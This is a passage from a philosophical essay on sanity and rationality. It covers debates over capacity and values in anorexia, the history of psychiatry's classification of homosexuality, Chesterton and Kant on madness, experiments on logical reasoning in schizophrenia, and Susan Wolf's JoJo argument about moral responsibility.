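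His main counterexample is an imaginary patient he calls E. She is 34 and has idolised thin women since adolescence, above all her mother, whom she admired for her beauty and self-control. Thinness became the most important thing in her life. She gave up tennis and travel and drifted away from her friends and family. When her doctor tells her that she will die within a year without therapy, she says that she is willing to take the risk and cannot imagine her life without anorexia. The illness has strengthened a value she already had, so that value is not pathological if only values foreign to the person can be.

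Tarasenko-Struc acknowledges that no one knows how many real patients resemble E. Many violate more familiar norms of rationality. Some have false beliefs about their bodies, which Gadsby attributes to a disturbance in how the brain represents body size. One patient whom Tan's team interviewed did not believe she could die, "because you have to be really thin to die, and I'm fat". She may care about her life as much as anybody, but she misjudges the risk.

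Other patients are in conflict with themselves. Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, concluded from detailed interviews that anxiety can override what patients believe, so that they refuse food for reasons other than the ones they give. Their preferences then become unstable. A patient who says that she would rather die than gain weight may be making sense of her fear after the fact. Tarasenko-Struc replies that everyone in those interviews had already accepted treatment, so they were more likely than other patients to be torn. He adds that a strong fear is compatible with a real preference. For example, someone terrified of needles may truly prefer a serious risk to an injection.

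Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, try to take such conflicts seriously without judging what anyone values. They argue that to decide for herself, a person must have values and be able to call on them, weigh them against one another, and act on the result. A severely depressed patient who doesn't care whether she lives or dies may have no values to weigh. They quote a woman with anorexia who badly wanted to eat the melon her mother had brought to the hospital, but whose hands shook until she wanted to throw it across the room. She had made a decision but could not carry it out. By contrast, they think a man who wants a surgeon to amputate a healthy leg, because it feels alien and distresses him, may be using his values perfectly well.

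This approach explains what is wrong in many cases of anorexia without calling thinness a bad goal. But by its standard, nothing is wrong with E, who has values, weighs them and acts on them. On Caplan's view too, she merely has an extreme preference.

### When the illness lasts for decades

E might seem to have most in common with patients who have been ill for many years. *Key features of illness and treatment experiences in longstanding anorexia nervosa* (Kiely, Hay and Conti, 2025) reports that up to 20% of people with anorexia have a persistent illness. A commonly discussed set of criteria for "severe and enduring" anorexia requires that the person has been ill for more than three years, has had at least two suitable treatments, and is still underweight and impaired. According to the interview study *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, the longer an eating disorder lasts, the more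 it shapes the person's identity, and recovery can come to seem as distressing as the illness.

Patients with anorexia are often less wholehearted than this suggests. *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* (van Elburg, Danner and colleagues, 2021) describes a fictional but typical patient, Emma. She is 39, has been ill since she was 15, and lives alone at a dangerously low weight. She does not want to die, but she cannot change how she eats, which clinicians describe as "want but cannot". Her goals are ordinary, but she fails to act on them.

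Isis Elzakkers and colleagues assessed 70 women with anorexia who had been ill for an average of 8.6 years. According to *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, clinicians judged that 46 of the women had full capacity to decide about treatment and 24 had diminished capacity, and the standard interview gave similar numbers. The women had the most trouble seeing how the facts applied to them. Van Elburg and colleagues add that over two years, the women with diminished capacity kept making poorer decisions, even when the researchers allowed for weight and depression. They also remained worse at applying the facts to themselves when they gained weight. This counts against the idea that starvation alone explains the problem, but the findings concern judgement about the illness and give little evidence about whether the women's values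 changed.

In 2022 Jennifer Gaudiani and colleagues proposed a category of "terminal anorexia" for people over 30 who have had high-quality care and who clearly and consistently decide, with the capacity to do so, that further treatment is futile. In *Terminal anorexia, treatment refusal and decision making capacity*, Jefferson objects that the proposal treats a patient's refusal both as an effect of starvation and as a competent choice. These descriptions are in tension, although an illness can influence a decision without removing the ability to make it.

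The refusal may also rest on a factual mistake. *"Terminal anorexia nervosa" may not be terminal* (2024) tests the criteria on 782 patients at American treatment centres, 51 of whom met the first three, and concludes that the condition may not be terminal. A woman who refuses treatment because she thinks it cannot help may therefore be wrong about her prospects without valuing thinness above life. Psychiatrists may make the same mistake. In *A Survey of Canadian Psychiatrists’ Attitudes Towards Palliative Care Approaches*, 48 of 69 psychiatrists agreed that further treatment would be futile for a patient with anorexia in a written example.

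*Three Sources of Incapacity in Anorexia Nervosa* (2026) proposes that patients cannot decide for themselves because of deep inner conflict, compulsion and irrationality. Conflict and compulsion fit Emma. Only irrationality could apply to E, and showing that it does requires explaining what is irrational about her without just citing her diagnosis. Doctors disagree about whether patients with anorexia have capacity. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, asked physicians who treat eating disorders whether such patients lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions. In Japan 23% thought so, compared with 32% in Britain and 35% in the United States. Physicians who thought so gave more weight to the patients' values.

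### Calling disapproved ends sick

Psychiatrists have good reason to be wary of judging values. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until December 1973, when its trustees voted to remove it from the DSM. Opponents forced a member vote, but 58% of voters upheld the decision in 1974.

Caplan regards the vote as typical of the whole field. He says no new test had refuted the old view, and psychiatrists had changed either their moral judgement or their willingness to express it while gay activists were protesting. He quotes Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who led the Association's work on the change. When asked whether he would also remove fetishism and voyeurism, Spitzer replied that he had not given it much thought, perhaps because the people concerned "have not yet organized themselves and forced us to do that".

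Caplan is right that protest mattered, but so did evidence. The American psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported in 1957 that expert judges could not tell the personality tests of 30 gay men from those of 30 heterosexual men, and rated both groups as similarly well adjusted. Spitzer also argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's life in general. Many gay people were content and functioned well. The activists made psychiatrists face a question they could have answered earlier, but that does not make the answer merely political.

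The Association still kept a diagnosis for people who were distressed by their homosexuality or wanted to change it. It renamed this diagnosis in 1980 and removed it in 1987. Under this diagnosis, a man who had learned to hate his desires was ill, but a contented man with the same desires was not. Alexander's distinction between goals and unwanted urges would, by itself, give the same result.

The accounts of irrational goals differ in how well they would have prevented the mistake of treating homosexuality as an illness. If coherence is the only standard, nobody can call a consistent desire irrational, which protects gay people but also means that Gibbard's woman who starves is not irrational. Tan's evidence for pathological values would have made both homosexuality and drapetomania look pathological, because in each case the desire and the diagnosis were bound to occur together. *A lived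 experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes a similar complaint about anorexia, that assessors infer incapacity from the illness itself. Parfit's argument protects people only if their critics are right about what there is reason to want, and a psychiatrist of the 1950s could have insisted that there was no reason to prefer one's own sex.

Gert and Culver's account does better because it names particular harms. Loving someone of the same sex does not in itself cause death, pain or disability. A gay man in 1960 might lose his job or his freedom, but other people caused those losses. In *Philosophy in Medicine* (1982), Culver and Gert do not count suffering as a malady if a separate cause, such as a wrestler's hold, keeps it going. Their account also does not make the runaway slave irrational, since loss of freedom is on the list of harms and escaping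 it is an adequate reason for risking death. Both conclusions depend on keeping the list short. A doctor who added "missing out on a normal family life" could have brought back the diagnosis of homosexuality as a disorder.

E chooses one of the harms on the list, and nobody else benefits from her death, but she can reply that thinness and self-mastery are worth it to her. If Gert accepts any reason that a competent patient regards as adequate, and she passes the standard tests of competence, he has to call her decision rational. He can call it irrational only by denying that she is competent. If his evidence is how highly she values being thin, he is still judging her by her values.

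## Logic without common sense

A patient such as E can pass the standard interview of decision-making capacity and still not seem sensible to an ordinary person. Several writers have thought that madness takes away this good sense but leaves reasoning that may even be sharper than usual.

### The madman's reason

The English writer G. K. Chesterton claimed in *Orthodoxy* (1908) that "the madman is the man who has lost everything except his reason". One of his examples is a man who thinks that everyone is conspiring against him. If they deny it, he points out that conspirators would deny it too. He is right, because guilty and innocent people are about equally likely to deny a conspiracy, so by Bayes' rule their denials should hardly change his mind. Chesterton thought that such a man wins arguments because he is not held back by a sense of humour, charity or "the dumb certainties of experience".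 He also thought that the madman sees too much purpose in things. If a healthy man kicks his heels for no reason, the madman takes it as a signal to an accomplice.

Chesterton found it hard to say where the mistake lay. His best answer was that the theory explains many details but leaves out most of the world, including the fact that other people are busy with their own lives and don't care about this man. Their indifference makes a conspiracy unlikely even before anyone denies it. A man who ignores it is weighing his evidence badly, so his reason is more impaired than Chesterton supposed.

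Chesterton also claimed that reason breeds madness, and that mathematicians and chess players go mad while poets seldom do. His only evidence was anecdotal. He said, for example, that the logic of predestination had driven the poet William Cowper mad. He used the madman mainly to attack materialist philosophers rather than to explain mental illness, and he found their systems as complete and cramped as the madman's.

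According to Scholten's *Schizophrenia and Moral Responsibility* (2016), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant held in 1798 that all forms of madness share one feature, the loss of *sensus communis* and its replacement by a private sense. The Latin phrase means "common sense", by which Kant meant the ability to check a judgement by asking whether everyone else could share it, rather than practical know-how. One of his examples is a man who sees a light burning on his table in broad daylight when someone standing nearby does not. A sane man would take the other person's report as a reason to doubt his own eyes.

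Unlike Chesterton, Kant thought that madness can affect reason. He traced delusions of persecution to a faulty imagination, and said that these patients interpret what they imagine so cleverly that they would deserve respect "if only the data were true". But he blamed deranged reason when a patient claimed to have squared the circle, and a failure of understanding when a patient's speech made no sense.

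Many patients can still use other people's judgement. In Kaliuzhna and colleagues' experiment, patients with schizophrenia took more advice about the dates of events than healthy people did. Cardella (2020), in *Rationality in Mental Disorders*, quotes a man who thought that people wanted to kill him and sell his flesh to restaurants for cannibals. He could see how this looked from outside, admitting that "this seems to be a bit difficult to believe, honestly", but he gave that little weight.

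Kant's test also has to allow for communities that are wrong. When a town believed that a phantom anaesthetist was gassing people at night, a resident who doubted it would not have failed the test merely by disagreeing with the neighbours, because Kant asked whether others could accept a judgement, not whether they do. The test is less helpful with a patient who sincerely thinks that everyone would agree with him if they knew what he knows.

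### Living by rules instead of feel

In the twentieth century, psychiatrists in the phenomenological tradition, which tries to describe what an illness is like for the person who has it, developed the idea. The French psychiatrist Eugène Minkowski wrote in 1927 of "morbid rationalism", the effort to run life by fixed rules where other people go by feel. Cardella cites a later case that fits this description, C.D.B., a 27-year-old man with schizophrenia. Nothing was obvious to him. He kept asking why things happened and what they meant, and he felt he needed a general theory before he could act.

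The German psychiatrist Wolfgang Blankenburg thought the central problem in schizophrenia was a loss of "natural self-evidence", the sense that ordinary things go without saying. His best-known patient, Anna Rau, said that knowing what is appropriate is a matter of feeling, and that it was strange not to know the simplest things. Facts would not have helped her much. Even if someone had taught her a rule about how long to look at a stranger, she would have needed another rule for when to apply it.

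The American psychologist Louis Sass used the term "hyperreflexivity" for attention to what people normally take for granted, such as the movements of the tongue in speech. Cardella quotes a patient who felt like a machine when walking, as if someone else were doing the walking, talking and writing. Anyone who thinks about each step on a staircase may stumble, and Sass thought that in schizophrenia this kind of attention extends to a person's whole sense of self. He concluded that such people are estranged from their emotions, instincts and bodies rather than from reason.

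*Understanding incomprehensibility* (Wendler and Fuchs, 2023) presents an account in which schizophrenia disturbs the basic sense that one's experiences are one's own. Hyperreflexivity, or excessive self-observation, is then a way of compensating, much as a man who has lost the feeling in his feet has to watch them as he walks. Chesterton would be right that too much thinking can drive a person mad if hyperreflexivity came first, but on this account it follows the disturbance.

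Patients' descriptions are good evidence that many of them rely on deliberate reasoning where other people do not. Researchers have to test how well these patients reason by giving them problems to solve, because the descriptions are poor evidence of it.

### Syllogisms that offend common sense

Before these tests, some psychiatrists believed that schizophrenia impairs logical reasoning itself. Cardella and Gangemi (2015) describe the von Domarus principle, proposed in the 1940s, which holds that patients treat two things as identical because they share a property. *Schizophrenia and logic* (2014) gives the classic example of a patient who hated war and believed he was Switzerland.

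Written out, his argument is that Switzerland hates war, he hates war, and so he is Switzerland. Healthy people often accept similarly flawed arguments if they already believe the conclusion. *Are people with schizophrenia more logical than healthy volunteers?* (Owen, Cutting and David, 2007) used this tendency in an experiment with 17 patients with schizophrenia from two London hospitals and 19 healthy people. The groups were similar in age, education and estimated IQ before illness. All the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs. Participants read 15 short arguments aloud. They had to accept the first two sentences of each as true and then decide whether the third was true.

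In eight of the arguments, the conclusion was absurd but followed from the premises. For example, if every building talks loudly and hospitals do not talk loudly, then hospitals are not buildings. In the other seven, the conclusion was believable but did not follow. For example, if the sun is always in the east when it rises and it is in the east now, it does not follow that the sun is rising, because the premises allow it to be in the east at other times too.

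The patients gave 8.76 logically correct answers on average, compared with 6.21 for the healthy volunteers. Owen and colleagues suggested that the patients were either better at logic or worse at common sense. They thought the evidence favoured weaker common sense but left the question open.

The patients' higher scores may not mean that they reasoned more logically. Common sense gave the wrong answer to every question, so the healthy volunteers scored below the 7.5 expected from tossing a coin. On the believable but invalid arguments, the patients were right 36% of the time and the volunteers 17%, both worse than a coin toss. A patient who paid less attention to the content, or sometimes guessed, would therefore have seemed more logical on these questions. Guessing cannot explain how the patients got 78% of the absurd but valid arguments right, but the volunteers got 63%, and the difference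 was small enough to be due to chance.

A high score on a logic test can come from strong reasoning or from the loss of something that competes with it. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which Deglin and Kinsbourne gave syllogisms to patients who were having electroconvulsive therapy, which can temporarily suppress one side of the brain. With the right hemisphere suppressed, patients followed the logic even when it conflicted with their beliefs, and they answered faster and more confidently than they had without the treatment. With the left hemisphere suppressed, the same patients tended to answer from their knowledge of the world. The treatment is unlikely to have taught anyone logic, so it probably removed something that usually competes with it. In healthy people, success on such problems goes with stronger reasoning and more reflective thinking, according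 to *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*.

A team in Copenhagen later repeated the experiment with 38 patients and 38 healthy people. The team used the same arguments and added 14 in which logic and common sense agreed. Participants worked alone on paper, so no examiner could accidentally hint at the answer. The table gives the share of correct answers on the arguments that both experiments used.

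| Type of argument | London patients | London healthy group | Copenhagen patients | Copenhagen healthy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with an absurd conclusion | 78% | 63% | 54% | 80% |
| Invalid, with a believable conclusion | 36% | 17% | 29% | 36% |

In Copenhagen the patients had no advantage over the healthy group and did much worse on the absurd but valid arguments. The healthy group was mainly hospital staff and medical students, and it scored higher on intelligence tests. Once the researchers adjusted for intelligence and other cognitive abilities, no difference between the groups was significant. The London result may therefore have depended partly on which healthy people took part.

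*Exploring logical reasoning abilities in schizophrenia patients* (Mirian, Heinrichs and Vaz, 2011) compared 25 patients with 26 healthy people on five types of argument. The patients did worse on all five, but not significantly worse after allowing for IQ. Both groups reasoned better when the material fitted common beliefs, so common sense still influenced these patients.

The best support for an advantage comes from a different kind of problem, in which people have to make a rule false. Suppose the rule is "if there is no red square on the left, there is a yellow circle on the right". To break it, one must put something other than a red square on the left and something other than a yellow circle on the right, but people tend to choose the shapes that the rule mentions. Mellet, Houdé and colleagues (2006), in *When a schizophrenic deficit becomes a reasoning advantage*, gave a task that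 invites this kind of mistake to 26 patients and 26 healthy people. The patients mostly avoided the mistake and did significantly better. The researchers also gave a control version to 11 more patients to check for random answers, which Owen's experiment did not do.

This resistance to traps does not extend to every familiar bias. In *Investigating the Specificity of Dual-Processing Deficits to Delusions*, Tzotzoli, Goozee and colleagues (2026) tested 26 patients and 22 healthy people with similar estimated IQs before illness. One question described Linda, a bright former activist, and asked whether she was more likely to be a teacher or a teacher who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, but people often choose it because it suits the description. Patients made this mistake less often than healthy people in a 1997 study that Cardella cites, but in the 2026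 study the two groups did about equally well on nine questions about such biases (3.50 and 3.45 correct). The patients did worse at picking the odd word out of four (15.06 and 18.18 correct out of 25) and, after a hint, on seven logical problems (5.25 and 6.00). The groups were too small to rule out modest differences in bias, but the pattern is close to the opposite of the one Chesterton described.

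### Ignoring the wording and the odds

People's choices can depend on how the options are worded, which psychologists call a framing effect. Suppose a researcher gives someone £50 and offers a choice between a sure outcome and a 40% chance of keeping it all. People gamble more often when the sure outcome is described as "lose £30" than as "keep £20", although the two are identical. Someone who is free of this effect chooses more consistently.

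Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Hypothetical decision making in schizophrenia*, gave choices of this kind to 46 patients and 34 healthy people. The patients did not gamble more when the alternative was a certain loss. But in a second task, in which participants accepted or rejected gambles with varying gains and losses, the patients' choices depended less on what each gamble was worth on average. People who pay little attention to any feature of a choice will also ignore the misleading ones. Brown and colleagues thought that the more impaired patients had trouble working out the value of a gamble, while the less impaired ones lacked the usual biases. Only the less impaired patients resemble Chesterton's madman.

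Across many studies, people with psychosis make worse decisions about risk. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* reports a pooled analysis of gambling tasks in which 4,264 people with psychosis did worse than healthy people by 0.57 of a standard deviation. This moderate difference is similar to what researchers find in other clinical groups.

### Whether common sense is part of rationality

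Cardella concludes that schizophrenia and delusional disorder damage common sense and social knowledge but leave rationality fundamentally intact, and that patients use their reasoning to compensate for the loss. Bell and colleagues also place the problem in social thinking, but they still call delusions epistemically irrational.

One of Cardella's examples is a neuroscience graduate student with schizophrenia who was sure his neighbour had entered his room at night and put a tracking device in his abdomen. His doctors pointed out that the door and windows had been locked. He answered that the neighbour had broken himself down into atoms, passed through the barrier and reassembled himself on the other side. He said there was no incision because the device had gone in the same way. He later wrote that he had been fighting to preserve his rationality.

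The student's story does not contradict itself, but countless other stories also fit a locked room and an unmarked abdomen, including the story that there is no device. Logic excludes only the stories that conflict with the facts. Choosing among the rest depends on their prior probabilities, which most people judge from ordinary knowledge of walls, bodies and neighbours. The student had as much evidence as anyone that people cannot pass through walls. If he took the idea seriously because he had lost common sense, that loss damaged his epistemic rationality, even though his logic was sound.

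Cardella relies on an experiment by Owen and colleagues, who describe common sense as practical rationality, separate from formal logic. In their terms, a patient who loses common sense loses one kind of rationality but keeps another. Cardella's conclusion therefore holds only if "rationality" means something close to logic.

She could defend it with an argument she takes from Rhodes and Gipps, who, like Campbell, draw on Wittgenstein's certainties. Nobody believes "I have a body" or "this is my hand" because of evidence. A man who suspects that persecutors have replaced his hand with a perfect robotic copy cannot refute the idea by looking at his hand, and neither can his doctor. If no evidence supports the certainty, a patient who doubts it is not ignoring evidence. This argument may be right about someone who doubts that he has a body. It works less well for the student, because there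 is plenty of evidence about what neighbours can do.

Common sense is often wrong, so rationality can hardly require people to believe whatever their society believes. But people can give shared knowledge a lot of weight without treating it as infallible. A scientist who overturns one accepted belief relies on thousands of others to test it.

Logic is not always intact either. Cardella describes Gillett's case of Mrs A, who had delusional disorder and had killed her baby. Mrs A reasoned that our souls are judged after death for what we do and decide, that her baby had not done or decided anything, that the baby therefore had no soul, and that killing her did not matter. Gillett found it hard to see what was irrational in this, but the argument is invalid. The premises imply at most that there would have been nothing to judge the baby's soul by, not that she had no soul. The last step also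 needs the premise that only beings with souls matter. Many healthy people would miss these gaps, but they would reject the conclusion at once.

General cognitive problems weaken Cardella's case further. She attributes patients' lower scores on logical problems, and their haste in the beads task, to general difficulties with memory or thinking instead of a fault in reasoning. The studies that allowed for IQ partly support her, and there is little sign of a special schizophrenic logic like the one von Domarus described. But if an illness lowers someone's IQ and this makes them worse at following an argument, the illness has made them reason less well. A comparison that allows for IQ leaves out part of that harm. Tzotzoli and colleagues estimated that their patients' average IQ was 106 before they fell ill, compared with 94 when tested. The study excluded anyone who scored below 80, so other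 patients may have lost more.

### Arguments that sane people ignore

Someone who rejects Mrs A's conclusion without finding the flaw in her argument has not refuted it. Two bloggers have argued that sane people constantly reject conclusions this way, and that they are often right to do so.

*Reason as memetic immune disorder*, a 2009 post by Phil Goetz on the forum LessWrong, argues that insisting on consistency can leave people more vulnerable to harmful ideas. Goetz noticed that adult converts to a religion often follow it more zealously than people who grew up with it. Lifelong members have learned which commandments everyone quietly ignores, whereas a convert who has just read the Bible may try to obey them all. Cultures contain harmful ideas, but also blind spots that stop people from acting on them, which Goetz compared to immunity. These blind spots are illogical, so someone who insists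 on consistency may lose their protection. Hadfield may be an extreme case, since many Christians admire Christ's sacrifice without concluding that they should get themselves killed, but he also had a head injury and delusions. Goetz's converts were not ill, so his examples show how sane people can come to behave strangely, not how psychosis begins.

Scott Alexander described a similar habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who had rewritten ancient history, and found him completely convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other cranks argued as well as Velikovsky for theories that could not all be true. Alexander concluded that, on subjects he did not know well, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true. He now sides with the experts even when he cannot say what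 is wrong with the case against them.

Bayes' rule supports him. Suppose he would find a skilled case for a new theory of history convincing 90% of the time if the theory were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Finding the case convincing should multiply his odds on the theory by only 1.5. If he gave it one chance in 1,000 beforehand, he should now give it about one in 670 and still disbelieve it. An expert who also finds true theories convincing 90% of the time, but false ones only 1% of the time, should raise the same one chance in 1,000 to about 8%. It can therefore be epistemically rational not to accept an argument one finds convincing, especially for someone who is easily fooled.

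Holding on to a view despite an argument one cannot answer does not by itself make anyone sane, because deluded people do it too. Cardella quotes a man who believed that he was decomposing and that worms were eating his organs. When his psychiatrist asked how he could still be alive, he replied, "Well, how do I know?" His parents had also told him that it was not true, but he still believed it. Like Alexander with a clever pseudohistorian, he met an argument he could not answer and kept his view. But Alexander relies on what historians have concluded after checking one another's work, while the patient relies on a conviction that nobody else shares. Kant would have said that the patient had only his private sense to rely on.

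Relying on shared judgement is a disadvantage when that judgement is wrong. Alexander thinks that people who don't rely on it are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but also that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false. Goetz's example is the American belief that all people are equal, which coexisted with slavery for generations because a blind spot kept people from applying it. A slaveholder who could not answer an abolitionist's argument but kept his view was doing what Alexander does with Velikovsky, and most of his neighbours would have thought him sensible.

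## Sanity as the ability to see facts and values correctly

The American philosopher Susan Wolf argued in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) that a sane person must be able to see values as well as facts correctly. She reached this definition while working on a problem about blame. She would say that the slaveholder whose neighbours thought him sensible was not fully sane.

### Acting from one's own values

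People do not usually blame someone for what she does under hypnosis, and they blame a kleptomaniac less than an ordinary thief. In the 1970s several philosophers explained this by saying that such actions do not express who the person really is. Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and want to stop. One hates his craving and wants to act on his wish to stop, while the other doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt thought that only the first has a will of his own, because he wants a particular desire to move him. This is close to Alexander's distinction between goals and urges. Gary Watson instead identified the real person with her values, and Charles Taylor with her ability to examine and change herself.

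Wolf called these theories deep-self views. They hold, roughly, that a person is responsible for an action if her will governs the action and her deep self governs her will. Faraci and Shoemaker explain in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) that part of the appeal is that people can be responsible even if everything they do has earlier causes, because an action is still a person's own if those causes worked through what she values.

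But her values have causes too, and she did not choose them. A theorist could add a further level, at which she approves of her values, but the same doubt would apply to her approval. Wolf thought some people's values show that this is a real difficulty.

### JoJo and the definition of sanity

JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He grows up at his father's side, admiring him. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this kind of person, he emphatically answers yes.

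Wolf's argument has seven steps.

1. JoJo's desires govern what he does, and his deepest values govern his desires.
2. So if the deep-self view were complete, he would be fully responsible for his cruelty.
3. He is not fully responsible, since it is doubtful that anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.
4. So responsibility requires something more.
5. It cannot require people to have created their own deepest selves, because nobody has done that and most people are responsible.
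6. JoJo differs from most people in being unable to tell right from wrong, so he cannot correct the values his father gave him.
7. The missing condition is therefore sanity, the ability to "recognize and appreciate the world for what it is", in fact and in value.

This definition is modeled on the English legal test of insanity, which asks whether a defendant knew what he was doing and knew that it was wrong. Wolf thought that beliefs about what matters should depend on how the world is, as beliefs about chairs do.

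Better reasoning of the kinds described so far would not make JoJo sane in this sense. If he became better at choosing means, he would run a more efficient secret police. If he became more coherent, he might lose an occasional twinge of pity, since it conflicts with everything else he values. More evidence about his prisoners would not help either, because he already knows that torture hurts. He can revise himself, but he judges every revision by his faulty values. Wolf's sane person can correct herself because she has some sound values, which she can use to recognize what is wrong with the others.

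### Whether JoJo is possible

Although a whim hardly expresses a person's deepest values, JoJo's arrests express his ideal because he values having the power to act on whims. His acting on whims is therefore no reason to doubt the first step.

Some followers of Kant raise a more serious doubt. Christine Korsgaard has argued that anyone who acts for reasons must value herself as a being who does so, and that consistency then requires her to value other such beings. If she is right, JoJo is incoherent, and enough coherence would cure him. The argument is weakest in moving from valuing oneself to valuing others. JoJo can say that he values himself for being a ruler's son, which his prisoners are not. A Kantian then has to show that JoJo is committed to valuing something he shares with them, and many philosophers doubt that anyone has shown this.

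### What people think of JoJo

The third step rests on intuition. When Faraci and Shoemaker taught the example, their students needed a lot of coaching before they agreed with Wolf. So the two ran an experiment at Bowling Green State University in Ohio. Three groups of thirty students each read a different version of the story and rated how blameworthy JoJo was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

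The first version described a cruel dictator and left out his childhood. The second was nearly Wolf's own story but added that the country was entirely cut off from the outside world. In the third, JoJo also spent a year abroad at 21 and learned that other leaders treated their people with respect, but he came home and ruled as his father had.

| Version | Average blame | Most common rating |
|---|---|---|
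| No childhood described | 5.80 | 7 |
| Raised by his father, cut off from the world | 4.77 | 6 |
| The same, with a year abroad | 4.93 | 5 |

Students blamed Wolf's JoJo significantly less than the dictator without a history, but still more than "somewhat", and none of them thought him entirely blameless. The year abroad made no significant difference, though the researchers had expected JoJo to seem more blameworthy once he had seen an alternative.

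These ratings count against Wolf's claim that JoJo is plainly not responsible. They fit better with the weaker claim that he is less than fully responsible, since his upbringing lowered his rating by about a point. Wolf could use the third version in her favour. If seeing a better way of life would not have changed JoJo, perhaps the students thought that he was unable to learn. Faraci and Shoemaker reply that a man raised like this may ignore what he sees abroad, and that the students may have thought he should have worked out for himself that cruelty is wrong. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because nobody asked the students what they thought JoJo could understand.

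"Blameworthy" is also ambiguous. Watson distinguished finding fault with someone's character from holding him to account, and Brink and Nelkin's *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013) uses mental illness to illustrate the difference. An attack may show real malice, and the victim may reasonably have hard feelings about it, even if serious illness left the attacker with no fair opportunity to act otherwise, though resentment tends to fade in such cases. A student who gave JoJo a 5 may have been judging how cruel he is, whereas Wolf's argument concerns whether he can fairly be held to account.

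### Unable to know, or merely ignorant

The fifth step is to ask what responsibility requires if nobody creates her own self. Wolf answered in her later book *Freedom Within Reason* (1990) that it requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*, sets out an odd consequence of this view. A swimmer who sees a drowning child and could not bring herself to do anything but save it still deserves praise, but someone who does wrong deserves blame only if she could have done right. Wolf thought nobody has reason to want the ability to act against good reasons, so the swimmer lacks no ability worth having.

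The sixth step requires that some wrongdoers could have done better. Otherwise, everyone who does wrong shares JoJo's excuse. Wolf's example was Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be marking papers. Rose knows what she should do, and nothing prevents her from doing it. Russell doubts that the line between JoJo and Rose is so clear, since Rose did not choose her dispositions either, and tiredness or a bad upbringing may explain why she stayed on the sofa. Wolf accepted that the ability to do otherwise comes in degrees and that others often can't tell how hard it was for someone to do right. That is plausible about Rose, but it means that responsibility also comes in degrees, while calling people sane or insane suggests a sharp boundary.

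R. Jay Wallace instead thought that people are responsible if they have the general power to grasp moral reasons and control themselves accordingly, whether or not they could have used it on a particular occasion. Similarly, it is fair to expect a professional ballplayer to make an easy catch even though he drops this one, because he has the general skill. On this view, the distinction between Rose and JoJo does not depend on what caused Rose's lapse, provided that JoJo really lacks the general power.

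Faraci and Shoemaker question whether JoJo is unable to know right from wrong. He understands that some things should be done and others should not, and is only mistaken about which are which. Not knowing that cruelty is wrong is different from being unable to know it, just as a man who has never heard Finnish does not know the language but may be able to learn it. To show that JoJo is unable to learn, Wolf needs evidence of how he responds to teaching, and her one-paragraph story does not include any.

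### Disagreement and diagnosis

Wolf applied her account to slaveholders, Nazis and the male chauvinists of her father's generation. She thought they were less than fully responsible because they could not help having the mistaken values their societies gave them. She admitted that it would stretch ordinary language to call a male chauvinist even partly insane.

Edelson (2022), in *Moral Sanity Reformulated*, objects that Wolf's definition of sanity turns moral disagreement into illness. Thoughtful people disagree about euthanasia, for example. If there is a truth about the matter, one side has failed to see it, and Wolf seems to imply that this side is insane. The other side would then have to excuse its opponents instead of arguing with them, although people often want to hold others responsible for holding wrong values after careful thought.

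Wolf anticipated part of this. In her view, sanity is an ability, which people can have without using. Someone may do wrong because she was too lazy to think or too greedy to care, so a wrong action is only weak evidence of insanity. But this reply does not cover Edelson's careful opponents, who were neither lazy nor greedy. Wolf's reply would be stronger if she added that abilities can fail even when people use them well. A good mathematician sometimes gets a proof wrong after checking it carefully, and nobody concludes that he can't do mathematics. Only a failure that is large, persistent and immune to correction would then count as insanity.

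When asked how we know that we are saner than the slaveholders, Wolf pointed to wide agreement and to our success in getting around in the world and meeting our needs. Edelson infers from this that chauvinists were sane in the 1950s, are insane now, and would become sane again if opinion moved back. This is unfair to Wolf, who offered agreement as a reason for confidence in our values and did not say that it makes them correct. Opinion about who is sane could therefore change without anyone's sanity changing.

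This reply doesn't remove the practical worry, because whoever makes the diagnosis has to rely on current opinion. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and listed ideas about reforming society among its symptoms. American psychiatrists also relied on current opinion when they classified homosexuality as a disorder.

Losing responsibility can also harm a person more than it protects her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts P. F. Strawson's point that we stop resenting people we regard as incapable of ordinary relationships, but then see them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Biopolitical Philosophy's *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025) criticises philosophers for describing madness and addiction as the absence of responsible agency. When people call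 an activist morally insane, they no longer blame her for her opinions, but they also no longer have to answer them.

Edelson proposes defining moral sanity as the ability to justify one's actions by general principles, whether or not the principles are right. People on both sides of the euthanasia debate then count as morally sane, while a young child who judges only by her feelings at the moment does not. But JoJo could count as morally sane too, by saying that rulers may do as they like with their subjects. Hadfield also had a principle, that one ought to die if it will save mankind. The proposal lets dissenters count as sane by giving up the connection with the truth that made sanity more than a form of coherence in Wolf's account.

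Wolf's view that sanity requires a connection with the truth also assumes that there are truths about value. Hume would not have accepted that, and Street would see JoJo as another coherent eccentric. Faraci and Shoemaker mention a middle position, on which moral truths are whatever reasonable people would agree to live by. On that view JoJo is still wrong, but his failure may reflect how little he has dealt with other people as equals.

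### Moral ignorance and delusion under one word

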